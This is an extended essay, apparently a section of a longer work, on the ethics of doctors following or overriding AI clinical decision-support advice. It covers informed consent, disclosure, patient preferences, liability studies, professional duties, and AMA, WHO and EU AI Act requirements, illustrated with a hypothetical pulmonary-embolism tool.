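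The paternalism doesn't grow in the same way as the system becomes more accurate. Whether PE-TER is excellent or merely adequate, Dr Parker takes over her patient's decision when she hides the full dose because she thinks the patient would choose badly. A better system can make the patient's loss greater, because the information she withholds is more valuable. But predicting clots and bleeds more accurately doesn't give the software or the doctor a better claim to decide which is worse for this patient.

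This arithmetic became the centre of a public argument in August 2026, when the medical journal JAMA published the opinion piece *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its writers include the investor Vinod Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel, who co-wrote the 1992 paper on four models of the doctor-patient relationship. They claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering medically relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, so keeping a doctor involved to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

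In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel said that the better the AI gets, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be an error. In the three-centre test of a clot detector, radiologists and software did best together, but this doesn't refute him, because the software alone made more errors than the radiologists did. In the diagnostic experiment by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who could consult it, which is the sort of result he has in mind.

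The American Medical Association disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop and that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. That is true, but it hardly answers the claim that doctors make the tests less accurate. He made better objections to the evidence, pointing out that many of the studies were simulations and that not all of them support the thesis, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, an Italian news report. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick quotes, also called the claim unproven because the studies weren't done in real-world medicine. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026) compares such studies to licensing exams, which test a doctor's reasoning apart from the rest of her work.

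Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and attributes this to a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment. Critics want better evidence before such rules are made, but he says the evidence can't be gathered without them. Researchers could gather some of it without new rules by running a system alongside doctors, hiding its answers from them, and comparing both sets of answers once the outcome is known, although this can't show how patients would respond to the system.

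Both sides have interests at stake. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son and co-author Neal runs a virtual primary care company. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he finds it entirely plausible that doctors sometimes make outcomes worse by overriding AI. Doctors have a stake too. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep the final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. On Funer and Wiesing's view, wanting that authority does not in itself justify keeping it. They argued in 2024 that doctors still needed their freedom to decide because of AI's existing limitations, so they would have to reconsider if those limitations disappeared.

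The dispute is mostly about the doctor's approval, not the patient's. A system that worked without a doctor could still ask the patient how she feels about another bleed, show her both sets of risks and wait for her answer. Dr Parker could not then hide the full dose from her, though the system's developers might. The fourth JAMA task, prescribing in line with guidelines, would do little for this patient because the guidelines leave her treatment open, so somebody has to find out what she wants. TecnoAndroid reports that Whyte also cited a study in *Nature* in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models. A patient who can't explain her fears to a chatbot is no better off than one whose doctor never asked. The case for dropping the doctor's approval is therefore much stronger for reading scans than for choosing between the risk of a clot and the risk of a bleed.

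### How rejection differs from deference

Whether a clinician defers to AI advice or rejects it, the patient can lose an option she should have had, and the same two checks protect her in both cases. The clinician also needs to justify either choice, but Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, warn that if every case needed a second physician, AI would make diagnosis slower. The clinician therefore has to be able to give her reasons quickly.

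A doctor's silence is more likely to be deceptive when she rejects AI advice than when she defers to it. If she rejects the advice, she has usually read it and preferred something else, so she knows of an alternative with something in its favour, and her silence about it is harder to explain as an oversight. If she defers, she may never have formed another view and so may have nothing to conceal. This difference doesn't apply to a doctor who habitually dismisses alerts without reading them.

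Rejecting AI advice is the lesser fault in another respect, because Dr Parker has at least made a judgement. If her patient asks, "Why not a blood thinner?", she can answer and perhaps change her mind. Dr Burke, who followed the AI's advice because she was in a hurry, has no reasons of her own to give. So the risk that clinicians abdicate their judgement is much greater when they defer to AI advice than when they reject it.

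The pressures on doctors also differ. In research by Shared CAIRE, a project on AI decision-support tools, clinicians and actors playing patients all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. But a doctor who followed the software and one who ignored it will not feel equally safe in court. If Funer and Wiesing are right about quasi-commands, the fear of blame will mostly push doctors towards deference. A hospital that punished every unexplained override would add to that pressure. It might deter doctors who would overrule PE-TER because a patient is afraid of bleeding, as well as those who would do so because they hate computers.

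Finally, deferring to AI advice spreads mistakes differently from rejecting it. If every doctor in a hospital defers to PE-TER, every patient gets treatment based on the same weighting of clots against bleeds, which fails all the patients who would weigh them differently. Doctors reject its advice for different reasons, so their mistakes are more scattered. This limits the damage any one doctor can do, but it also makes the damage harder to find and repair, since developers can correct a program's weighting once, whereas hunches have to be corrected one doctor at a time.

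## Whether patients must be told about AI advice

Dr Parker could tell her patient that she used PE-TER, that it recommended a full dose of anticoagulant, and that she disagrees with the recommendation. Most of the debate about disclosure concerns only the first of these, whether doctors must reveal that they used AI. A hospital could disclose this with a notice in the waiting room, but a patient who read it still wouldn't know whether her doctor had copied the software's recommendation, weighed it or ignored it.

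When a doctor silently defers to AI advice, the patient doesn't learn where the recommendation came from. She hears "You need a blood thinner" and assumes that her doctor worked this out. If the doctor silently rejects the advice instead, she doesn't learn that there was a disagreement, and she may also not hear about an option or a risk.

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends that a patient with prostate cancer have his prostate removed instead of having the tumour monitored. She explains the operation and its risks, including impotence and incontinence, but doesn't tell him that an AI system led her to recommend it. Cohen asks whether the patient has given informed consent, and whether the doctor would have violated his rights if she had instead overruled the system without telling him.

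### Four arguments for disclosing the use of AI

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, examines and rejects four arguments that doctors must disclose their use of AI. He asks only whether it is wrong for a doctor not to disclose, and leaves open whether disclosure might be wise or admirable.

The first argument is about risk. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, asks whether doctors must warn patients that even the best opaque systems are open to cyberattacks, systematic bias and mismatches between the system's assumptions and the patient's background. Hatherley answers that people who alter images to fool medical AI mostly want insurance money, and that nobody expects warnings about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres. Hatherley adds that doctors should give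 an unreliable system a very narrow role or not use it at all, and that doctors don't warn patients about their own biases.

The point about bias is the least convincing. A patient who distrusts one doctor can ask another, but if both use the same biased software, the second opinion may just repeat the first. Older people in Germany raised this worry in focus groups run by Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care*). A patient who doesn't know about the software can't ask for an opinion formed without it. *Race in the Machine* argues that people of colour in particular should be told about medical AI, since it probably encodes centuries of unequal care. But such a patient learns very little from hearing that AI was used unless her doctor can also say how well the system works for people like her.

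Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm make the argument from rights. They hold that patients may refuse diagnosis or treatment planning that involves AI, because people have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Patients can't use this right unless they know that AI is involved. Hatherley objects that the right is far too broad. Many people had rational concerns about managed care, in which American insurers hold down costs partly by limiting treatment, but that didn't give patients a right to opt out. Respecting such a right might also require hospitals to keep a second set of scanners that work without AI.

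Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, defend a narrower right that avoids most of these objections. Writing about language models, they distinguish a patient's wish to keep AI out of her care from a demand that the hospital provide a parallel service without it. The wish can matter a great deal, especially if the software would send her records to an outside company, but the demand is harder to justify. Even the narrower right requires that patients be told before the doctor consults the system, since Dr Parker can't forget PE-TER's recommendation once she has read it. A notice in the waiting room would help by prompting patients with strong objections to speak up.

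The third argument is that using AI is material, meaning significant enough to bear on the patient's decision. Hatherley discusses Findley and colleagues, who count information as material if it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their minds about consenting. Hatherley's first objection uses Cohen's comparison of AI with everything else that influences a doctor. A doctor may be drawing on vague memories of a lecture, what other doctors did during her training, recent journal articles and her last 30 patients. Cohen thinks most patients would find it odd if she listed all this, and the law doesn't require it.

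Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) replies that working with an AI model differs from consulting a journal article. One difference is that an article describes patients in general, while PE-TER makes a recommendation about a particular patient. In that respect, its advice is more like a colleague's opinion than a half-remembered lecture. Doctors don't tell patients about every conversation with a colleague, but a patient would usually want to know if a specialist had looked at her case and recommended the opposite treatment.

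Hatherley also argues that patients' preferences can't determine what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but he would have no duty to tell them that he is gay. This is a good reason not to settle the question by opinion poll. Hatherley adds that there is no evidence that people avoid doctors who use algorithms, and that a reasonable patient wouldn't avoid them, because algorithm aversion is irrational. There is now some evidence on the first point. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that 60% of US adults in a recent survey would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, though they may still accept treatment. On the second point, Temsah and colleagues note that patients from groups missing from a model's data may have sound reasons to doubt its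 advice.

The materiality test gives a clearer answer about the content of the advice. In the earlier example, PE-TER's higher estimates of the clot risk made the full dose the better choice for a patient who considers a clot and a bleed equally bad. Those estimates are material to her decision, even if it makes no difference to her that a program produced them.

The last argument Hatherley considers is that software threatens patients' autonomy by bringing in values they don't share, such as Watson's emphasis on longer survival. He also cites DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control, although some patients would accept looser control to avoid dangerous lows. He replies that a textbook can reflect the same trade-off, and doctors don't tell patients which textbooks influenced them. He thinks the threat to autonomy is negligible as long as the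 doctor knows which values are built into the system and discusses the options with the patient. If the doctor can't explain an opaque recommendation, telling the patient that it came from AI won't help.

He is right that disclosing AI use does little for patients' autonomy. But his reply assumes that the doctor knows which outcomes the software prioritises, and a doctor who defers uncritically hasn't checked. The patient could notice a mismatch with her own priorities if she were told that the software prioritises tight control of her blood sugar, which makes dangerous lows more likely. So the autonomy argument supports disclosing the recommendation and its trade-offs more strongly than it supports disclosing that the doctor used AI.

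### Consent and untested software

If a doctor chose treatments by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, any reasonable patient would want to know. Cohen considers whether opaque AI is similar, but suggests it is more like aspirin if doctors have good reason to believe it works. This implies that doctors must disclose AI only when they lack such evidence. Cohen asks why anyone who wanted that result wouldn't simply require the evidence.

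In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue that consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as it does with surgery, but not the use of software that a doctor has reason to think is faulty, because patients can't assess or correct the fault. The people who test, approve and buy the software are responsible for making sure that it is safe, effective and fair. Hatherley similarly fears that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid accountability for harm. Adding a paragraph about AI to an admission form, which few patients read and none can negotiate, doesn't help a hospital find out whether PE-TER underestimates the risk of bleeding.

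Spector-Bagdady and London accept that consent is appropriate for some uses of AI. A patient can decide whether to let a chatbot screen her for depression before she books a therapy appointment. But patients and clinicians usually can't opt out of a sepsis alarm built into the hospital's records system.

PE-TER has features of both. The hospital might run it on every scan that shows a clot, regardless of what individual patients think of it, but the choice between the full dose and monitoring depends on this patient's values. Spector-Bagdady and London's warning is a good reason not to ask her to accept the software's defects, but it doesn't justify keeping its recommendation from her or hiding uncertainty that remains after proper testing. If researchers have little data on people with kidney disease like hers, the estimate of her bleeding risk is uncertain whether it comes from PE-TER or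 from Dr Parker.

### What the law requires

About half of American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would tell the patient, and the rest require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find material. Cohen concludes that under either standard, a doctor who doesn't mention AI will usually not be liable. He thinks a claim is more plausible if the patient asks about AI and the doctor misleads her, if the system is especially opaque, if it plays an unusually large role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to cut costs. Even then, he isn't sure a court would agree.

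An AI system's outsized role in a decision matters most when the doctor defers to it. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case, a patient agreed to an operation by one surgeon but another performed it, which violated the duty of informed consent. Cohen thinks the comparison with AI becomes stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the system's recommendation. If a doctor deferred uncritically, the patient's lawyer might argue that the patient consented to treatment on a doctor's advice but never received such advice. No court seems to have accepted this argument, and Cohen is unsure how persuasive it is.

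Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, also conclude that, with a few exceptions, consent law doesn't require physicians to disclose that AI helped them make a treatment recommendation. They rely on Cohen for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Gerke told Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law. Gerke and Simon's paper is mainly about software that writes up consultations, and they think doctors' ethical duty to tell patients about that software is probably broader than any legal one.

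Legislators have started to add specific rules. California requires providers to disclose when they use generative AI to write messages to patients about clinical information, unless a physician reads and reviews the message. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes two European rules. Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, patients must be told when they interact directly with an AI system. Article 7 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

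The Californian rule wouldn't cover PE-TER, because PE-TER doesn't write to patients. Article 50(1) wouldn't either, because only the doctor interacts with PE-TER. The Italian rule would, but as the review describes it, that rule is about the use of AI, so it might not require Dr Parker to say what PE-TER recommended or that she disagreed. These laws are only examples, and doctors elsewhere may face stricter ones.

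Ordinary consent law may protect the patient here more than any of the AI laws. If Dr Parker hid the full-dose option from the patient, she could breach her duty to disclose reasonable alternatives even in a state with no law about AI. Whether she would be liable for following or rejecting bad advice is a separate malpractice question.

### What patients say they want

In the American surveys that Stanford Health Policy reports, 63% of respondents said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about the use of AI in their care. Patients' answers vary more when researchers talk to them at length. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) spoke to 16 patients and 11 physicians in Liège, Belgium. One patient said he trusts his physician and wouldn't ask a plumber which tools he uses. Another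 wanted to be told so that he would know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

The comparison with a plumber works for the use of AI, but not for its recommendations. A customer who doesn't care which wrench the plumber uses may still want to know that the pressure reading suggests replacing the boiler and that the plumber would rather patch it.

Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) held 15 focus groups with 87 patients in the United States for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI, dispute its recommendations and correct its mistakes, and some had found errors in their own medical records. To dispute or correct a recommendation, patients need to know about it. The sample was 93% white, and nearly half had worked in healthcare. None reported any experience of AI in their own care, so their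 views were mostly about a hypothetical situation.

There is more agreement about who should have the final say over the software. Richardson's participants expected clinicians to keep final discretion over treatment plans, and the patients in Liège wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible. Preferring the doctor to the machine doesn't mean that patients want the doctor to decide for them. The 30 people aged 65 or over in Parchmann's focus groups in and around Ulm wanted decisions to take account of the patient's preferences and stage of life. But some wanted no part in deciding whether to use AI, some wanted to be able to demand it, and others wanted a right to reject it.

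In *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 patients in Basel, Switzerland, and found that many left AI to their doctors. The researchers, who say they value patient empowerment, worry that this makes patients passive. Some of these patients may just have sensibly decided to trust an expert. But one said he didn't feel intelligent enough to judge AI, which sounds less like a choice. Dr Parker could tell such a patient that he can know how much he would mind another bleed without understanding PE-TER.

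### What Dr Parker could say

The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises advice from Michelle Mello and colleagues, who warn that telling patients about every piece of software would be impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests that doctors needn't mention a program that corrects their grammar, but should disclose a risk estimate for a particular patient or a list of options ranked by AI. By that standard, doctors should disclose PE-TER's recommendation.

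It is harder to decide what to tell patients when the clinician and the AI disagree. Several physicians in Liège feared that AI findings that conflicted with their own assessment would make patients anxious and lead to needless procedures. That worry is reasonable for false alarms, and Dr Parker needn't pass on a finding she has good grounds to think is a misreading. But if the disagreement is about how to weigh the risks, the patient should settle it, and hiding it from her to help her think more clearly would be epistemic paternalism.

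She could say:

> "You have a small clot in your lung. We can either give you a full dose of blood thinner or watch you closely without it. The software we use recommends the drug, which makes another clot less likely. I lean towards watching you, because you've bled before and the drug makes bleeding more likely. Which would worry you more, another clot or another bleed?"

Dr Parker tells the patient what both options are, what PE-TER recommended, and that she disagrees with it. She doesn't pretend to know how PE-TER reached its answer. She gives a reason for the drug that holds whether or not PE-TER relied on it, so the patient can judge the treatment without judging the software. She ends by asking about the patient's fears, which also helps to make the decision justifiable to the patient. If Dr Parker had said, "The computer wants you on a blood thinner, but it's up to you," the patient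 would have had to choose between deferring to the machine and following her own fears. The patient wouldn't have known she had a choice if Dr Parker had said only, "We'll keep an eye on it."

The mention of the software is short, which is probably what most patients would want. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that participants preferred the shortest disclosure offered, which said only that the doctor had written the message with the support of automated tools. Dr Parker can add the numbers if the patient wants them.

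If Dr Parker's estimate of a risk differs from PE-TER's, she should give the patient both, say which she finds more credible and why, and consult a colleague if the choice depends on which is right. One participant in Ulm asked whom to trust if the AI predicted a good outcome and the physician hesitated, and a patient can't be expected to work that out alone.

If she agreed with PE-TER, she could say, "The software recommends the blood thinner. I've looked at your history, and I agree." She would still need to mention monitoring and ask about bleeding. A doctor who can't honestly say she has looked at the history and agrees is deferring uncritically, and should look at the history before she says anything.

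## What clinicians owe patients when they use AI advice

Dr Parker can honestly say "I've looked at your history, and I agree" only if she has done some work first. She has six duties. She should know what the system's developers validated it for and, where she can, form her own view before reading its output. She should check the advice against this patient's evidence and values, and have a reason whether she follows it or rejects it. She should record what she did and remain answerable for it. No single professional code seems to list all six duties, but each has some support in professional policy or the ethical literature. Critics could object that each asks too much of a busy doctor.

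### Before reading the advice

Dr Parker can't judge whether PE-TER is reliable for a 75-year-old with failing kidneys unless she knows which patients its developers tested it on. The American Medical Association (AMA) treats this as a matter of both good practice and legal risk. In its November 2024 policy document, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the AMA warns that doctors may face a claim if they choose a tool without evidence of clinical validation or use one on patients it wasn't intended for.

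But a doctor can't audit software, and the AMA concedes that physicians often don't learn that a company has added AI to their records system. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes a report that lists a lack of transparency mandates among the remaining problems. So the duty has to be modest. Dr Parker should know what task the system performs, what kind of patients it works for, and roughly how often it is wrong, but she needn't read the validation study. The hospital could give her this information on a single page. If nobody can supply that page, she has no good grounds for letting the advice outweigh her own judgement.

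The second duty, forming a view before reading the AI's advice, makes doctors notice when the advice changes their minds. A doctor who had planned to monitor the patient and then reads "full dose" has to notice that she is changing her plan. If she had read the advice first, she might never have thought of monitoring.

Forming a view before seeing the software's advice doesn't protect a clinician when both make the same mistake. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that this false confirmation occurs in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

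Clinicians can't always form a view before seeing the AI's advice. When software moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue, the radiologist knows its assessment before she opens the file. The benefit of forming a view first is also uncertain. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, whether physicians did so made no significant difference to their final accuracy. Some doctors also use AI because they lack the expertise to form a good view. The AMA wants decisions influenced by AI to be made by a physician who could provide the same service without it. Read strictly, that would rule out a family doctor who uses skin-lesion software because she isn't a dermatologist, though she may benefit most from it. The duty to form a view first is most reasonable when the choice is open and the possible harm is serious, as with the small clot. There, the doctor can record a first view in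 a few seconds by writing "monitor?" in the notes.

### Checking it against what the patient says

Omeljančiuk and colleagues borrow three questions from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two. Dr Parker can't accept PE-TER's advice to give the "full dose" as an answer to the third until she has asked what information about the patient the software lacked and which outcome the patient fears more.

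This third duty takes time, and patients can be mistaken or untruthful. Some software is used to check what they say. NarxCare, which American doctors and pharmacists use, scores each patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) reports that the full list of factors behind the score is not public. According to the legal scholar Oliva, whom the paper cites, the factors include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy. A patient may travel far because she is going from doctor to doctor for drugs, or because she lives in a rural area. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for such "doctor shopping" had cancer.

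Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also describe a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb. A hospital discharged her because of a high score, without letting her explain why she might need opioids. It later turned out that her pet's medication had ended up in her record and raised the score.

They argue that the hospital both treated her unfairly and lost control of the software. In their view, human control over AI is meaningful only if the software, staff and rules together respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. Those people include patients, who are the only source of some relevant facts. If staff give a patient's word no weight against a score, her reasons can't affect the decision, even though a human formally makes it.

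They describe three ways this happens. Doctors may treat the patient as a source of data and not as someone with knowledge to offer. After repeated dismissals, a patient may lose confidence in her ability to contribute. Or a patient who can explain herself may keep quiet because she expects nobody to take in what she says. The case of the pet's medication illustrates the first well. Their evidence for the other two is thinner, and rests partly on what they find easy to imagine about patients with high scores.

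Giving testimony due weight means asking for it and letting it prompt a check. Clinicians can't believe all of it, because a person who is misusing opioids might give the same account as the woman with endometriosis. In her case, checking the prescriptions behind the score would have exposed the mistake. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that testimony matters less in radiology, where the software works from an image. Testimony matters a great deal when the patient knows something that isn't in her record, such as how her last bleed began.

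Refusing a patient a drug would be paternalistic if the doctor did it to protect her from her own choices, but probably not if he did it to protect his licence.

### Epistemic humility

Psychiatrists depend heavily on what patients tell them, but people often don't believe patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. In *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, McCradden, Hui and Buchman argue that clinicians who use AI in psychiatry need epistemic humility. By this they mean a commitment to treat decisions as tentative, revise them as new information arrives, and balance scientific evidence, professional judgement and the patient's own experience. Clinicians should ask for the patient's account, because many patients don't feel able to volunteer it.

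McCradden and colleagues describe a scenario in which a patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts and asks for treatment. A model predicts that he is unlikely to be in acute need, based on an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the staff refer him back to his outpatient clinic. The researchers say a humble clinician would accept that his distress is real and either admit him, if there is room, or send him home with more support, such as follow-up calls, a change of medication and an earlier appointment.

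McCradden and colleagues insist only that somebody examine a patient who says he is desperate before deciding that urgent care is the wrong place for him. They accept that it sometimes is, and don't claim that he must get a bed. A hospital with four free beds and nine patients asking for them might object that it needs the model because it can't admit everyone, but their position doesn't require it to.

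Any clinician can call herself humble. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* suggests a more practical form of humility for psychological diagnosis, which is to treat the AI's output as a provisional hypothesis to explore and test. A clinician who does this should be able to say what would change her mind, both about the output and about her own hunches. She isn't being humble about either if nothing the patient or the software could tell her would make a difference.

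### Reasons, records and answerability

Most guidance calls for doctors to explain why they depart from AI advice, but contains less about explaining why they follow it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that clinicians fail professionally if they decline, without justification, to use a tool shown to reduce errors. They also defend the "primacy of clinical judgement". These positions are compatible if primacy means that the clinician decides what to do for the patient, but not if it means that the clinician's reading of a scan should prevail over a more accurate one.

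A clinician who follows AI advice needs a reason that is about the patient, such as "its estimates hold for patients like her, and she fears another clot more than a bleed," and not just "PE-TER recommended it." Repeating the software's explanation may not be enough either. McCradden and colleagues point out that if a system reports a collapsed lung but highlights the patient's shoulder, anyone can see the mistake. If it predicts suicide and lists "history of suicidality" as the reason, however, the clinician has no objective way to verify that this history explains the patient's present state.

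If doctors had to justify following each piece of AI advice separately, the software might not save them any time. But for routine tasks, one reason can cover many cases. A radiologist who knows that a detector works well on scans like hers can rely on it and reconsider only when a scan is unusual. Treatment recommendations need a separate reason each time because patients' values differ.

The AMA says that doctors should document in the medical record any use of AI that directly affects patient care or medical decision-making. If Dr Parker noted only that she had used PE-TER, the record wouldn't show whether she had thought about its advice. A better note would be: "PE-TER advises full dose. Tested in over-75s with kidney disease. Patient fears another clot more than a bleed. Agreed." Doctors already spend too much of their day typing, and if they had to choose a reason from a menu, they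 would probably pick whichever was at the top. They should therefore have to write these notes only when the advice could change the treatment. The notes would also help a hospital work out its doctors' two error rates.

Finally, the clinician remains answerable. Software can't answer to a patient as someone with a duty to care for her, or put things right afterwards. If the treatment goes badly, Dr Parker should explain to the patient why she chose it, change course if necessary, and report any fault in the software. The AMA adds that patients should be able to ask for a further review by a licensed clinician. Dr Parker owes the patient an explanation even if she couldn't have found the defect, but that doesn't mean she is to blame for it. Similarly, a surgeon whose instrument breaks because of a flaw in the metal still has to tell the patient what happened. It is unfair for courts or employers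 to treat clinicians as at fault just because they are the ones who have to explain.

### What official rules require

Official rules mostly ensure that a human can intervene. The AMA says that, with few exceptions, medical decisions should have a human in the loop who can override the AI's output, and that the greater the potential for harm, the earlier this person should apply their judgement. In June 2026, the AMA adopted further policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. It also plans to work with regulators and developers on standards for validating and explaining decision support. The AMA is a professional association, so these are positions it campaigns for, not laws.

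The first of the six principles in the World Health Organization's guidance is to protect human autonomy. ITU (2022), the United Nations telecommunications agency, endorses all six. According to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*, the autonomy principle covers both patients' ability to make informed decisions and professionals' "meaningful oversight" of AI-supported decisions. It does not specify what a doctor must do for her oversight to be meaningful.

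Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that amendments had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which include most of the medical software that comes under the Act.

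A hospital could comply with all these rules about human oversight while Dr Burke, who followed PE-TER because her waiting room was full, went on prescribing the full dose to everyone. She was a licensed physician, she could have overridden the software, and she may even have taken a course on automation bias.

Legislators would find it hard to write a rule about when doctors should override AI advice, because the answer depends on the patient. But they could require some evidence that oversight works. For example, a hospital might have to show that its doctors catch a reasonable share of errors planted in the AI's advice without rejecting much good advice.

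### Why following can look safer

A doctor deciding whether to override AI advice also has to consider what will happen if the patient is harmed. The AMA says there is no clear legal standard yet for liability when doctors use AI, and Gerke noted that there is little case law. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected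 the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When he missed a brain bleed that the software found, about 73% thought him liable, compared with 50% when the software missed it too. Telling participants how often the software raised false alarms made them more lenient in the brain-bleed case. This is a practical argument for the first duty, since a doctor who knows the error rate can explain why she didn't follow the software's advice.

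Real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and talk to one another, and many claims never reach a jury, so these experiments are only a rough guide to what courts would do. Fear of liability may still influence doctors even if courts turn out to be more lenient. Suppose Dr Parker's patient thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad, so that monitoring does less harm on the invented figures used earlier. Anticoagulants are the usual treatment for pulmonary embolism, so if she chooses monitoring and another clot forms, she will have departed from both usual practice and the AI's advice. If she gives the full dose and the patient bleeds, she can cite both in her defence. A doctor who responds to that pressure, as Dr Cole did, is practising defensive medicine that the patient can't see.

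The same pressure is stronger with NarxCare. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, again citing Oliva, report that doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and may lose their permission to practise, although the score is formally only advice. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also quote clinicians who worry that fear of criminal liability will compromise their ability to give compassionate care.

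Following the advice doesn't guarantee that the doctor is legally safe either. If the software is wrong and she could have overridden it, a court may ask why she didn't. Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", people who absorb the legal consequences of a system's faults because they were the last human involved. A doctor may bear the blame for mistakes she didn't have the time or information to catch.

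The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a system and this stops them from avoiding harm, the AMA wants it to carry all the liability. It also wants developers of autonomous systems to be liable when those systems fail, and doctors to be exempt from liability for a system's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in this outcome, but the principle is sound. The exemption for doctors needs care, though, because it could reward them for not asking about a system. A doctor who ignored the one page her hospital gave her about PE-TER still had reason to know what was on it.

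### What hospitals and developers owe

Lack of time limits how much a clinician can fairly be blamed. Suppose a doctor receives 40 pieces of AI advice in a shift and would need three minutes to carry out all six duties for each. She doesn't have the two hours this would take. If only five of the 40 could change a patient's treatment, carrying out the duties for those five would take 15 minutes. She isn't at fault for relying on a well-tested system for the other 35. She may be at fault if she had the 15 minutes and didn't use them, or if she never told anyone that the work was impossible.

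Hospitals control much of this workload. The AMA says institutions shouldn't use AI whose risks they can't mitigate, and that AI shouldn't add to clinicians' burden. At a minimum, a hospital should check that a system works on its own patients, tell staff the results, and leave time to discuss treatments that depend on the patient's values. It should make monitoring as easy to order as the full dose. And it shouldn't fault a doctor who overrides the software for a good reason.

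Hospitals and regulators also choose what counts as success. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report Oliva's criticism that people judge opioid scores efficient if prescriptions fall, whether or not patients who lose their medication become mentally ill, turn to illegal drugs or kill themselves. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio see a wider pattern in which managers use AI to control professionals, much as factory owners once used the assembly line, and the doctor's expertise stops mattering. A doctor whose manager counts only prescriptions has little reason to ask a patient about her pain, though not every hospital is like this, and some doctors' habits could use more control.

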